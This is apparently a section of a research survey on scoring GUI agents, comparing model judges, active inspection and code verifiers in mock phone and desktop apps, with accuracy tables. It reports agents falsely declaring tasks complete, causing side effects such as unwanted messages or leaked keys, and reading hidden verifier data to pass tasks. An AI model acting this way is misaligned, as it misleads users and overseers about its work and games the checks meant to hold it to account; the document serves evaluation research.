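The judge, called GRADE, is a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) that follows a fixed procedure. In the first stage, the evidence layer, it goes through the recording one step at a time and notes what the agent did, which facts the screens confirm, which item the agent is dealing with, any comparisons the agent made and anything that blocked its progress. The judge discards steps that add no information.

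GRADE's notes matter because the final screen may not show evidence from earlier steps. For example, an agent might find a farm park, check its opening hours at step 9 and finish on a map. A judge given only the map would have no evidence of whether the park was open on Saturday, but GRADE's notes would include the hours.

In the second stage, the verdict layer, the judge compares its notes with each tier of the guideline. It then combines the results using explicit rules for conflicting evidence. For example, an attempt that otherwise looks complete can fail because of an unresolved obstacle. GRADE also reports which requirements the agent missed, so a person can check the judge's reasoning.

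### What 87% agreement means

Sui and colleagues tested GRADE on 879 attempts that people had labeled in three rounds of review. They also swapped in different models while keeping the procedure and guidelines the same:

| Model inside GRADE | Agreement with people | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.4% | 86 | 25 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 84.2% | 121 | 18 |
| Seed1.8 | 83.7% | 105 | 38 |
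| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.6% | 151 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 279 | 23 |

People judged 666 of the 879 attempts to be failures, so a verifier that failed every attempt would have agreed with them 75.8% of the time. GPT-4o did worse. Gemini 3 Pro did clearly better, but 86 of the 274 attempts it passed (31%) were failures. Using its verdicts would give a success rate of 31.2%, when the true rate was 24.2%.

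The models differed mainly in how many failed attempts they wrongly passed. Sui and colleagues trace most of these errors to small details that the judge overlooked, such as the agent selecting the wrong item. The verdict layer reduced Gemini 3 Pro's false passes from 106 to 86.

People overlook such details too. Five non-experts judged 100 attempts chosen for being visually ambiguous, and each agreed with the expert labels only 49% to 60% of the time. With the guidelines, their agreement rose to between 56% and 67%. GRADE agreed with the expert labels more often than any of them, at 72% without the guidelines and 73% with them.

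Task-specific guidelines raised the agreement rate by an average of eight points for people but by only one for the model, which weakens the argument that such guidelines make model judges reliable. They might help the model more on ordinary attempts, which this test left out. They also give people who dispute a verdict a written standard to argue from, a benefit the agreement rate doesn't measure.

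Judges of web tasks reach similar accuracy. Xue and colleagues report about 85% agreement with people for the judge they built for Online-Mind2Web.

### How instructions change a judge's mistakes

Developers sometimes want a judge to score single actions as well as whole attempts. If an agent takes fifty steps and fails, a single verdict can't show which steps were useful. CUARewardBench tests this skill on OSWorld attempts by seven agents, with the key good and bad actions labeled.

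*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same judges under two sets of instructions. With the first set, GPT-5 accepted 92.3% of good actions and rejected 61.6% of bad ones. With the second, it accepted 64.8% of good actions and rejected 86.0% of bad ones.

GPT-5's overall accuracy was similar with both versions, at 77.7% and 74.9%. But the first version was lenient and the second was strict, so they would give quite different scores to the same agent. A benchmark that reports only its judge's accuracy doesn't show whether the judge is lenient or strict. These results are for single actions, so they don't measure GPT-5's accuracy on whole attempts.

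Giving the judge more context can improve both sides of the trade-off. Shang and colleagues grouped the actions in each attempt by subgoal and had the judge consider what happened later in the group before scoring an action. With this method, the open model Qwen3.6-27B reached 81.2%, compared with 67.3% and 70.8% under the two standard sets of instructions.

### The same attempts scored by code and by a model

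OpenComputer provides the most direct comparison of model judges with code-based verifiers, which in its case read application state. Wei and colleagues had people assess 120 attempts, then scored the same attempts with the verifiers and with a model judge. The judge read the agent's log, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence and examined their screenshots. It could request more screenshots if those weren't enough.

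The code agreed with the human verdict on 113 attempts, and the AI judge agreed with it on 95. Both used the same checklist, and the gap was smaller on individual items, where agreement was 97.3% for the code and 92.2% for the judge. One wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task, so a judge that gets most items right may still misjudge many tasks.

In one of the judge's failures, an agent that had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighboring spreadsheet cells typed both words into one cell, which looks almost the same in a screenshot. Code that reads the workbook detects the mistake immediately. In a terminal window, the line reporting an error may have scrolled out of view.

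The size of the gap depends on the work that went into the code. Before the repairs described earlier, the verifiers agreed with people on 85.2% of these attempts, only six points more than the judge's 79.2%. A model judge had also helped to find the errors that needed repair. The benchmark excludes 17 tasks that code could not fully check, where a judge would have had the advantage. The result is strong evidence for using well-tested code where it can read the answer, but it doesn't show that a hastily written script would beat a good judge.

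*MobileGym* tested an agent before and after training, using 59 tasks on a real phone where code could not read the apps' data. Qwen3.6-Plus judged all 118 attempts, and the researchers reviewed its verdicts manually. They found 12 errors, of which 8 were false passes and 4 were false fails. GPT-5.4 also made 12 errors on the same recordings, though some were on different attempts.

The agent had some chance of completing each of the tasks in this audit. Qwen3.6-Plus made no mistakes when judging another 30 attempts at tasks that were far too hard for the agent. Including those attempts would lower its error rate from 10.2% to 8.1% without making it any better at judging difficult cases. Two judges' error rates are therefore comparable only if they assessed similar attempts.

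### When judge errors reverse a ranking

An error rate of 10% can reverse the order of two agents with similar abilities. Suppose they attempt the same 100 tasks, and the judge gets ten verdicts wrong for each:

| | Truly completed | Successes wrongly failed | Failures wrongly passed | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 52 | 7 | 3 | 48 |
| Agent B | 50 | 4 | 6 | 52 |

Agent A completes two more tasks than the other agent, but the judge credits it with four fewer. If the judge's errors are random and equally likely for every attempt, they will reverse a true gap of two tasks about 30% of the time and a gap of ten tasks about 2% of the time.

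Ten judging errors per agent cannot reverse a lead of more than 20 tasks. At worst, the judge wrongly fails ten of agent A's successes and wrongly passes ten of agent B's failures, which reduces A's lead by 20 tasks. In general, judging errors cannot reverse a lead larger than the two agents' error counts combined.

More tasks reduce the effect of random errors. With 1,000 tasks and the same two-point difference in ability, the chance of a reversal falls to about 11%. But they don't correct a judge's bias toward one agent. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 10% of each agent's successes but passes 5% of A's failures and 15% of B's, perhaps because B describes its work more confidently. A would score about 49% and B about 53%, however many tasks they attempted.

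The phone audit shows signs of such differences. Qwen3.6-Plus made 5 errors on the untrained agent and 7 on the trained one, while GPT-5.4 made 3 and 9. *MobileGym* suggests that the trained agent's more complex attempts gave the judge more statements that could mislead it. With so few errors, the differences could also be due to chance.

The errors had little effect on that comparison because the agents were far apart. The untrained agent actually completed 19 tasks and the trained one 43. Without correction, Qwen3.6-Plus's verdicts would have given 22 and 44, making the gain appear to be 22 tasks instead of 24. Qwen3.6-Plus misjudged three tasks for both agents, and such errors cancel out when they go in the same direction.

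The same arithmetic applies to *AndroidDaily*'s results. At GRADE's measured error rate, about 44 of an agent's 350 verdicts would be wrong. Seed1.8 passed 162 tasks and Seed2.0 Pro passed 159, a difference that gives almost no evidence of which is better. Gemini 3 Flash passed 217 and the smaller Step-GUI-30A3 passed 104. Gemini 3 Flash would still be ahead after correction even if every error had favored it, provided the error rate is about the same for both.

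### Sending the judge back into the software

Active verification is most useful when the recording leaves the outcome unclear.

*PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the judging between two models. A general-purpose model, the reasoner, works out what should be true if the agent succeeded and writes a short inspection task. The evaluator agent, itself a GUI agent, carries out the inspection on the phone.

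If the original task was to take two photos, the evaluator agent might open the gallery and look for two new ones. It then summarizes the original attempt and its own findings as a list of claims. The reasoner checks whether the claims confirm or contradict each other and gives a verdict.

In another example, an agent moved a note called "shy_king_copy.md" to a different folder as instructed, but the old folder still contained a file called "final_shy_king_copy.md". A passive judge confused the two names on a crowded screen and marked the attempt as a failure. The evaluator agent opened the destination folder and found the note there.

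This approach relies on inspection being easier than the original task. The evaluator agent, V-Droid, completed 64% to 67% of the inspection tasks on three phone benchmarks, compared with 28% to 54% of the original tasks. Inspections also took about half as many steps.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* reports a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 55.9% of OSWorld tasks as an agent and had a success rate of 83.1% as a verifier. The gap slightly overstates how much better the model is at verifying, because random guessing would get about half of pass/fail verdicts right but complete almost no tasks.

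About a third of V-Droid's inspections failed, and a failed inspection can mislead the judge. When Dai and colleagues added inspections based on a simple prompt, false passes fell from 7.7% to 2.6% of attempts, but false fails rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. Having the reasoner plan the inspection and compare claims brought both error rates to 3.4%.

### Choosing what to inspect

On a desktop computer, a judge can often inspect files and settings directly. *Interactive Reward Agent* describes a judge that turns the instruction into a list of conditions, such as "the exported image is on the desktop". To find evidence for each condition, it can choose to run system commands, open documents with specialized tools or click through the interface. The reward is the share of conditions it confirms, and a reward above 0.8 counts as a success.

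In one test, an agent updated a spreadsheet by typing a command, but the open window still showed the old values. A passive judge marked the attempt as a failure because of the outdated screenshot. The interactive judge read the file, found the new values and marked it as a success.

The paper introduces GUI-RewardBench, a set of 321 desktop attempts, to measure this kind of judging. In 192 of them, the judge needs to inspect a file the agent produced. Another 89 depend on hidden state, such as an application preference, and the remaining 40 can usually be judged from the screen. This mix favors active verification, so the results don't show how much it would help when the outcome is visible.

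The best passive judge got 78.8% of the verdicts right, and the Interactive Reward Agent, using GPT-5.5, got 86.9%. The agent gave 8 false passes and 34 false fails, compared with 9 and 59 for the passive judge. So in this test, inspection helped mainly by passing successful attempts that a passive judge would have failed. The remaining errors came mainly from badly chosen conditions, for example when the agent interpreted the instruction too literally or left out the requirement that a setting be saved.

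Giving a judge more access to the software does not by itself make it more accurate. When Qwen3.6 could inspect the software only by clicking through it, it missed more successes than it did from screenshots alone, apparently because it treated its own failure to find evidence as proof that the agent had failed. Adding the list of conditions and the direct tools reversed the decline.

*VeriCUA* trains the judge to decide what to inspect and when to stop. In one task, an agent had to add notes to every slide in a presentation. GPT-5.4, following written instructions, requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. The trained judge looked for a slide without notes and stopped when it found one, since one such slide was enough to show that the agent had failed.

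During training, the judge received the highest reward for a correct verdict reached without an inspection, and a larger penalty for a wrong verdict if it hadn't inspected anything. This taught it to inspect when the recording left doubt. A separate model, which was not updated during training, carried out the inspections. The trained judge had only 4 billion parameters, but it agreed with the correct outcomes 74.1% of the time, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 in the same role.

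### How much inspection improves accuracy

The three methods all beat the best passive judge they were tested against:

| Method | Attempts tested | Best passive judge | With inspection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRe, by Dai and colleagues | Phone tasks | 88.4% | 93.7% | 5.3 points |
| *Interactive Reward Agent* | GUI-RewardBench | 78.8% | 86.9% | 8.1 points |
| *VeriCUA* | Desktop, phone and web tasks | 65.2% | 74.1% | 8.9 points |

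The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the methods judged different attempts and used different underlying models. For instance, the passive judge in the last row used a much smaller model than the others. Comparisons within a row are more informative. The Interactive Reward Agent scored 6.2 to 9.1 points higher than a passive judge built on the same model.

Accuracy also varies by platform. The judge in *VeriCUA*, trained only on desktop tasks, correctly judged 82.0% of desktop attempts but only 62.8% of web attempts. It beat the best passive judge by five points on the web attempts.

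Inspection can also make a weak judge worse. VAGEN, the method in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If those are inconclusive, it looks at earlier screenshots, and it inspects the software only as a last resort. Its designers used strong models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the *VeriCUA* researchers ran it on their 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 64.0%, slightly below the best passive judge.

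The extra accuracy requires more tokens (the units of text or image data a model processes). With GPT-5.5, a passive verdict used about 3,000 tokens, while the Interactive Reward Agent used a median of 14,900. Its average was 59,500 because a few inspections ran very long. Dai and colleagues put ProRe's cost at about $0.06 per attempt. That is cheap for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, but scoring a training run with 100,000 attempts would cost about $6,000.

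Using an AI model as a judge lets developers train agents on tasks for which nobody has written a checker. *Interactive Reward Agent* compares three training runs. The agent trained with OSWorld's own scripts completed 34.9% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 34.0% when the judge provided the rewards on the same tasks and 33.5% when it provided them on automatically generated tasks. The judge was wrong often enough to affect a close ranking, but its rewards were almost as useful for training as the scripts. This is only one short comparison, and an agent might still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes over a longer run.

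SmartSnap has the acting agent gather the evidence for its own success. The agent knows what it did and can collect proof before it disappears. However, *Agentic Reward Modeling* points out that SmartSnap trains execution and verification together, so researchers can't simply attach its verifier to another agent. An agent that selects its own evidence might also learn to leave out evidence of failure, so a separate judge would still need to look for omissions.

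### When an inspection changes the result

A judge that clicks through an application can change what it is supposed to check. It might close a window with unsaved work, mark a message as read or accidentally finish a task that the agent left incomplete.

The GUI-RewardBench results may show this. The researchers ran OSWorld-style scripts after each judge had finished and used the output as the correct answer. The recorded actions were the same each time, but the scripts counted 171 successful attempts after the passive judges and 157, 164 and 152 after the three versions of the Interactive Reward Agent.

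*Interactive Reward Agent* acknowledges that a judge may alter the software it inspects. Replayed actions don't always produce the same result, so the judge may not have caused the whole difference. But the scoring method could hide damage the judge did cause. If a judge undid a successful change and then reported a failure, the script would also find a failure, and the verdict would count as correct.

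*VeriCUA* avoids this by recording the correct outcome before the inspection begins. It also gives each judge a fresh replay of the attempt and uses only attempts whose outcome stayed the same in six replays. This makes the measurement cleaner but excludes unstable software, where judging may be hardest.

VAGEN can limit its judge to read-only actions, so that several inspections can run one after another without a reset. This works well for commands that list files or print settings. It is harder to guarantee that an action is read-only in a graphical interface, where just opening a page can change a history list or an unread count.

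Active verification is also harder to repeat than passive judging, which lets researchers rescore saved recordings whenever a better model appears. It needs the software in the state the agent left it, and *VeriCUA* notes that replaying the actions may not restore details such as unsaved edits or open dialog boxes. On a live service, the relevant page may have changed an hour later.

### What an inspection still cannot see

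All three accuracy tests used software that code can check, because the researchers needed correct answers to compare with the judges' verdicts. The tests therefore don't measure how well active verification works in closed commercial apps, where it would be most useful. Judges also lack some of their best tools in those apps. On phones, VAGEN has no commands or scripts for checking files and must rely on the screen.

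In the earlier hotel example, an evaluator agent could open the list of upcoming trips and check that the Friday booking was gone. This is much better evidence than a message saying the company had received a request. But the evaluator would still see only what the travel company chose to display, and it couldn't confirm a refund that takes several days to appear.

If there had been two bookings for Friday, the judge would also have to work out from the recording or the remaining details whether the agent had cancelled the right one. A judge that inspected only the bookings page would miss side effects elsewhere, such as an unnecessary message to the hotel.

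## Hand-built mock applications with readable state

A mock application copies the screens of a commercial product and replaces the company's servers with a mock backend of data and program logic that the benchmark controls. In a mock travel app, the hotel booking from the earlier example would be a record in the benchmark's data, so the verifier could check which of the two Friday bookings the agent cancelled and whether it sent the hotel an unnecessary message. Afterward, the benchmark could restore the booking without paying for another room.

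A GUI agent works from the screen, so a mock app only has to reproduce what the screen shows. *MobileGym* calls its goal "interaction fidelity", meaning that a tap or a typed word should have the same visible result as in the real app, though the code behind it can be much simpler.

### How MobileGym imitates a phone

*MobileGym* runs in a web browser and looks like an Android phone. Twelve of its 28 apps imitate everyday ones, including WeChat, Spotify, Reddit, eBay and the payment app Alipay. The other 16 are system apps such as Settings, Contacts and Clock.

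The simulated phone also has the Android features that connect apps, such as notifications, permission requests and the back button. If an agent types half a message in WeChat, switches to Alipay to pay and then returns, the draft is still there. This matters because 93 of the 256 test tasks involve more than one app.

Developers planned each "hand-built" application by exploring the real app and writing down what the imitation should do. Coding agents then wrote the program. People operated the result, compared it with the real app and reported the differences for the agents to correct.

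### Two layers of data

Social and shopping apps need a lot of content to look realistic. The 12 everyday apps in *MobileGym* contain more than 190,000 items, such as posts, products and comments. The platform stores this content in a mostly fixed layer and puts everything the agent can change, such as settings, messages and orders, in a much smaller layer on top. The app combines the two layers when it draws a page.

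The platform needs to save and check only the small layer and the phone's own settings, which it stores as JSON, a text format for named values. To reset the phone, it loads a saved copy, which takes milliseconds. To start eight agents in a training group from the same point, it loads that copy into eight browser pages. Each agent then has its own data, whereas eight phones logged in to the same travel account would share theirs.

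Task designers can also edit the saved state to create situations that would be hard to arrange on a real account, such as a particular balance or order history. The benchmark has 416 task templates, 256 for testing and 160 for training. Filling them in with different names, amounts and starting data gives more than 27,000 distinct tasks.

### A comparison that finds an unwanted message

In one task, the agent has to add "Shape of You" to the user's liked songs in Spotify. Suppose it opens the share menu by mistake, sends the song to a WeChat contact named Xiaohong, and then adds the song to the list. With invented field names, the relevant parts of the two snapshots might look like this:

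```
                       Before       After
spotify.liked_songs    ["Yellow"]   ["Yellow", "Shape of You"]
wechat.sent.Xiaohong   []           ["Shape of You"]
settings.wifi          on           on
```

The verifier first checks the goal. "Shape of You" is now in the list, so the agent has done what the user asked. The verifier then finds every difference between the snapshots and sets aside the ones the task allows. The new liked song is allowed, but the message to Xiaohong is not, so the verifier reports it as an unexpected side effect.

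In any such comparison, the task designer has to allow for routine changes, such as a new entry in a "recently played" list. This is easier in a mock application than in commercial software, because the benchmark's developers decide what the application stores.

In training, *MobileGym* reduces the reward by a fifth if the agent reaches the goal but causes a side effect. The agent in the example would therefore get a higher reward than one that did half of a task without side effects. That seems reasonable for an unwanted song recommendation, but the reduction would be the same if the side effect were sending someone money.

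### A form for answering questions

About a third of the test tasks require the agent to report information, such as the current temperature in Beijing. Many phone benchmarks let the agent reply in its own words, then measure how similar the reply is to a stored answer or check whether it contains that answer.

Both methods make mistakes. If the stored answer is "34", a search would reject the reply "thirty-four degrees" and accept "either 33 or 34". Some small agents include their whole chain of reasoning in the reply, so the right number may appear even if the agent settled on a different one.

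*MobileGym* instead has the agent fill in a form in an app called AnswerSheet. Each field has a type, such as a number, a date or a choice from a list, and a hint, such as "Temperature (Celsius, integer)". An agent that is unsure whether the answer is 33 or 34 has to enter one of them, and the verifier can then compare that number with the expected one, within a tolerance if necessary.

The form makes the task longer, so agents get 15 extra steps. It also requires a strict format, so an agent that enters "34°C" in a number field fails, although any user would understand the answer. The score for these tasks therefore depends partly on how well an agent fills in forms, which may disadvantage weaker agents.

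### Success rates and side effects

The nine agents that *MobileGym* tested completed between 9.4% and 58.8% of the tasks:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attempts with side effects | Attempts wrongly declared complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.0% | 4.7% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 20.0% | 12.6% | 39.6% |
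| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 15.4% | 7.7% | 22.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think | 15.1% | 14.1% | 30.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 13.8% | 11.0% | 38.6% |
| Step-GUI-4B | 12.9% | 7.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 9.4% | 10.0% | 15.9% |

Qwen3.6-Plus completed the third-highest share of tasks but had the highest side-effect rate, equivalent to 37 of the 256 attempts, so side effects were not simply a sign of a weak agent. Longer attempts don't explain the pattern either, because Step-GUI-4B took the most steps on average and its rate was among the lowest.

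The last column is also worrying because Gemini 3.1 Pro reported success on most of the 41.2% of tasks it failed, so a user could not have relied on its reports.

Tasks that involved carrying information between apps were especially difficult. Gemini completed 33.0% of them, compared with 76.8% of tasks that consisted of an ordered series of steps.

A mock phone also lets researchers test actions that would be reckless on a real account. Gemini completed 67.9% of a set of 14 tasks involving payments, account changes and deletions. The researchers found no explicit refusals by any agent. The tasks measured whether agents could carry out these actions, not whether they should have asked the user to confirm first.

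### Memory and startup time

Each copy of *MobileGym* uses about 400 MB of memory and starts in about three seconds. An *AndroidWorld* emulator used about 4.5 GB on the researchers' equipment and took a median of 78 seconds to start. They measured the emulator's startup time without KVM, a Linux feature that lets virtual machines run much of their code directly on the processor, and it would usually start faster with KVM.

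The difference in memory matters more for large training runs. One server ran 256 copies of the mock phone in about 100 GB of memory and finished the whole test set in about six minutes. At 4.5 GB each, 256 emulators would need more than 1,100 GB. The mock phone uses less memory partly because it simulates less, while the emulators run a complete Android system and real apps.

### Other mock services

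*AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024) used a similar approach two years earlier. It simulates nine services modeled on products such as Venmo and Spotify, with data for about 100 fictional people. Agents write code that calls the services directly, so *AppWorld* doesn't test whether they can use a screen. Its verifiers check the final data and look for changes the task did not call for.

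Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, built a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. The full state of these apps is available to the verifier, which gives a reward only if that state exactly matches the target:

reward = 1 if final state = target state, and 0 otherwise

Under this rule, the message to Xiaohong would reduce the reward to zero. The rule works well for adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, which has only one correct result. A request to arrange lunch with a friend next week has many acceptable results, so it would need a more flexible rule.

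Ullrich and colleagues also used their control over the apps to vary the design and content. They ran more than 10,000 tests with seven agents, using versions with dark colors, a hard-to-read font, German text or misleading descriptions. The average success rate of one small model, Kimi-VL-3B, on these simple tasks ranged from 63% to 4% depending on the version. This suggests that a score from a single mock app may be a poor guide to how an agent would perform with a different design.

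Other researchers have copied particular products or workplaces. The REAL benchmark replicates 11 well-known websites. It uses code to check changes to their state and a language model to grade answers to questions. HealthAdminBench imitates health care administrative systems, such as patient records and insurers' websites. Mock systems are particularly useful there because the real ones contain private medical information.

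### OSWorld 2.0's websites and checkpoints

*OSWorld 2.0* combines 31 mock websites with a working Linux desktop and ordinary programs such as LibreOffice. The websites include imitations of Gmail (MailHub), Slack (TeamChat) and Chase's online banking (VaultBank). The different names make an agent less likely to close a tab and open the real Gmail, and they avoid trademark problems.

As in MobileGym, each site's state is JSON that the benchmark can load and read. Several agents can use the same running website because it identifies each browser by a cookie and keeps a separate state for each.

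In one task, the agent files an expense claim using receipts from an email account, bank charges and an earlier claim. Each task's verifier checks an average of 27 weighted checkpoints. According to Epoch AI, the strict score is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed.

Code determines 88.47% of the total score in *OSWorld 2.0*, and a model's judgments account for the rest. The model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email suits the situation or an edited image meets the visual requirements, instead of giving an overall grade. Its answers never determine more than half of a task's score.

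Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the published tests, agreed with people on 98.5% of checkpoints in a sample of 20 tasks. At that rate, its mistakes would barely affect the partial score, but they matter more for the strict score because one wrong judgment can fail a whole task. If the model judged three checkpoints in a task and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 4%.

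The highest scores in the original results, from June 2026, were 54.8% partial and 20.6% strict, both by Claude Opus 4.8. Steel's *osworld 2*, a leaderboard that collects published results, shows considerable progress since then:

| Agent | Partial score | Strict score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
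| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, on the offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |

These rows do not give a reliable ranking because, as Steel warns, the benchmark's June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading, and companies used different settings. Still, the two scores are far apart for every agent that has both. The best agents now get most of the way through these long tasks but usually miss at least one requirement.

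The software around a model also affects its score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) divided the work between a manager, an executor and an auditor, all using the same model. The auditor inspected the computer after each subtask, so the manager didn't have to rely on the executor's own report. With this setup, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine tasks (8.3%), up from three (2.8%) in the official results.

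For some tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* also checks for serious side effects. In one case, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab but left a secret key in one of the files. The benchmark has eight such checks, including ones for damaged documents and weakened security settings. These checks cover harms that the designers anticipated, whereas MobileGym's comparison can also detect changes that nobody thought to list.

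### Keeping the verifier's answers hidden

An agent may also be able to read the application state that a verifier reads. In tests with *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 extracted hidden application data in 16 of the 108 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, usually from the browser's internal data. If the hidden data included the values the verifier expected, an agent could copy them and pass without working out the answer.

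In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) took precautions against exposing answers in the page's code. Each of the 2,910 short web tasks focuses on one interface component, such as a date picker or a slider. If the agent had to set a slider to match a picture, and the page's code labeled the slider with `expected="62"`, a person looking at the screen would not see the label. But two of the benchmark's four setups give the agent text from the page's underlying structure, where such a label could appear.

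Guan and colleagues therefore keep the target values and success rules inside the page's running program and out of its visible text, element attributes and accessibility labels. Another program removes any attributes that developers added for testing, and a scan of all the pages confirms that none remain.

The page displays a success banner only after the agent reaches the correct state. Guan and colleagues argue that this timing prevents the banner from serving as a shortcut, but an agent could still try one option after another until the banner appeared. The limit of 20 steps makes this impractical for a slider with 100 positions, though not for a menu with three choices.

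*MobileGym* gives agents only screenshots, which makes its stored state much harder to reach. Desktop agents are harder to restrict because they may have a terminal and the browser's developer tools. The websites in *OSWorld 2.0* include a page where task authors can view and edit the current state. An agent that reached this page during a test might be able to enter the required result directly.

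### What it costs and what it leaves out

The 28 apps in *MobileGym* took about 60 person-days to build, even with coding agents. A typical everyday app took three or four days, and most system apps took less than one. Adding tasks takes less time once the apps exist. One developer working with coding agents added 30 tasks in about eight hours, including testing, although a fifth of them needed another round of corrections.

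That work covers the main uses of each app, but not all of its features. The mock WeChat has 100 page routes, while the mock eBay has only nine. In Settings, 46 of the 135 preference pages that an agent can reach are placeholders with nothing to change. An agent might try a sensible approach that works in the real app but not in the mock version. To reduce this risk, developers carry out every task themselves and check that the mock app and the verifier accept the reasonable alternatives.

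Much of what a company's servers do is also missing. *MobileGym* can store a fixed set of recommendations or advertisements, but they do not respond to the user as a live recommendation system would. It has no fraud checks, sudden delays or changes in company policy unless someone models them. In the hotel example, a developer could add a cancellation fee to the mock travel app but might not think to add a security check triggered by an unusual login.

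Researchers can model some of these changes when a task needs them. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent fills in a purchase order while a manager sends chat messages. One message makes an exception for a particular item, and another raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier.

A mock application also stays the same when the real one changes. If the real app gets a new layout, agents keep practicing on the old one until someone updates the mock.

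## Mock applications generated by coding models

In *MobileGym*, coding agents wrote the programs, but people still planned and tested each app. Several research groups have tried to automate nearly all of that work by having coding models write the mock application, its tasks and its verifiers from a small amount of material about the real product.

As in a hand-built mock, the verifier can read the app's data directly. For the hotel booking, the model might store each reservation with a status field, write a cancel button that changes the status to "cancelled", and write a verifier that reads the same field. But the button and the verifier both depend on the model's assumptions about how a cancellation works, which may be wrong.

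### From a description to a scored task

Liu and colleagues' ScaleWoB works in two stages. In the first, a coding agent receives a description of a real app's features, appearance and navigation, sometimes with screenshots. It drafts a requirements document, writes the app, reviews the result and revises the document before the next round. The agent went through 15 rounds to copy the Chinese video service iQIYI, adding a search history and a daily check-in during an early round.

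The finished app is a set of web pages with no backend server. It keeps its data in the browser's local storage, a small space on the visitor's machine reserved for each website.

In the second stage, the agent adds more mock content and receives the tasks and their completion criteria. It adds any missing features the tasks need and writes a verifier for each task. Liu and colleagues have the agent build the general app first, and they add related tasks in groups, so that the design doesn't favor a single route through a single task.

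Each app then offers three functions to the program that runs the benchmark:

- `getTasks` returns each task's number and instruction, plus the required format if the agent has to report an answer.
- `evaluateTask` takes a task number and any answer, reads the app's data and returns success or failure.
- `reset` clears the local storage and reloads the page.

One iQIYI task is to buy an artbook and create a new delivery address for "TestUser" at checkout. In simplified form, the verifier is:

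```
order   = first order whose title contains the artbook's name
success = order exists and its address contains "TestUser"
```

Liu and colleagues write that their verifiers can check success "with perfect precision". This verifier reads the order exactly, but it would pass an agent that also bought a membership by mistake, and it doesn't test whether the address is new.

The coding model also tended to put expected values into the answer format that `getTasks` returns. Liu and colleagues remove those fields before an agent sees the task.

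To find faults, they have a GUI agent attempt every task. If the verifier passes the attempt, they provisionally accept the task. If not, human experts determine whether the agent or the app caused the failure, and they send faulty apps back to the coding agent with repair instructions. This works well for finding missing buttons and overly strict verifiers, but poorly for finding lax verifiers, because the experts don't review attempts that pass. Random manual checks may catch false passes, and people verified every app and task in the released benchmark.

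### Recalculating the ScaleWoB average

The released benchmark has 120 tasks in 63 mock phone apps. Many are based on requests from 86 volunteers. One volunteer's request for help finding and reminding students in a WeChat group who had not handed in an assignment became a task in a mock chat. Half of the tasks take more than 20 steps, and 46 require the agent to return information in a fixed format.

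| | All 120 tasks | 46 tasks with a returned answer | 74 tasks without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.8 | 42.50% | 30.43% | 50.00% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.75% | 28.26% | 45.27% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 29.58% | 13.04% | 39.86% |
| MAI-UI | 19.58% | Not run | 31.76% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 9.17% | Not run | 14.86% |
| Average of the agents | 27.92% | 23.91% | 36.35% |
| People | 92.08% | 85.87% | 95.95% |

In the 27.92% average, tasks that two of the agents never attempted count as failures. In early trials, MAI-UI and GUI-Owl-1.5 could not produce answers in the required format, so Liu and colleagues ran them only on the other 74 tasks. GUI-Owl-1.5 completed 11 of those (14.86%), which is 9.17% of all 120 tasks, the score in the first column. The same calculation reproduces MAI-UI's 19.58%.

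Giving those tasks a zero makes the average a poor measure of how well agents operate the apps, though it is defensible because both agents had already failed at the format. On the 74 tasks that all five agents attempted, the average was 36.35%. The three agents that attempted all 120 tasks averaged 36.94%. Both figures are about nine points higher than the published average and more than 55 points below the human score.

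The agents used models from around the start of 2026, so newer ones would probably do better. The human score will stay useful for longer because it shows that nearly all of the tasks can be completed and that the verifiers accept most correct attempts. This matters most for the 11 tasks with precise gestures, such as dragging a slider to a set position. Gemini 3 Pro completed five of them, and the other agents completed fewer. People completed all 11, so broken controls in the generated apps don't explain the agents' failures.

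### Starting material and hidden logic

A picture of an app doesn't contain its rules. How a coding model fills that gap depends on what it has to work from.

**Screenshots** provide the least evidence about how a site behaves. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) introduces VeriEnv, in which GPT-5.2 recreates a website from screenshots. The model writes the site, a database and a small programming interface that lets verifiers query the data. It then opens the site in a browser, tests it and fixes what doesn't work. A screenshot of apartment listings may show a "sort by price" menu, but not whether the site sorts by the lowest rent in a building or the average, so the model's choice is a guess based on similar sites.

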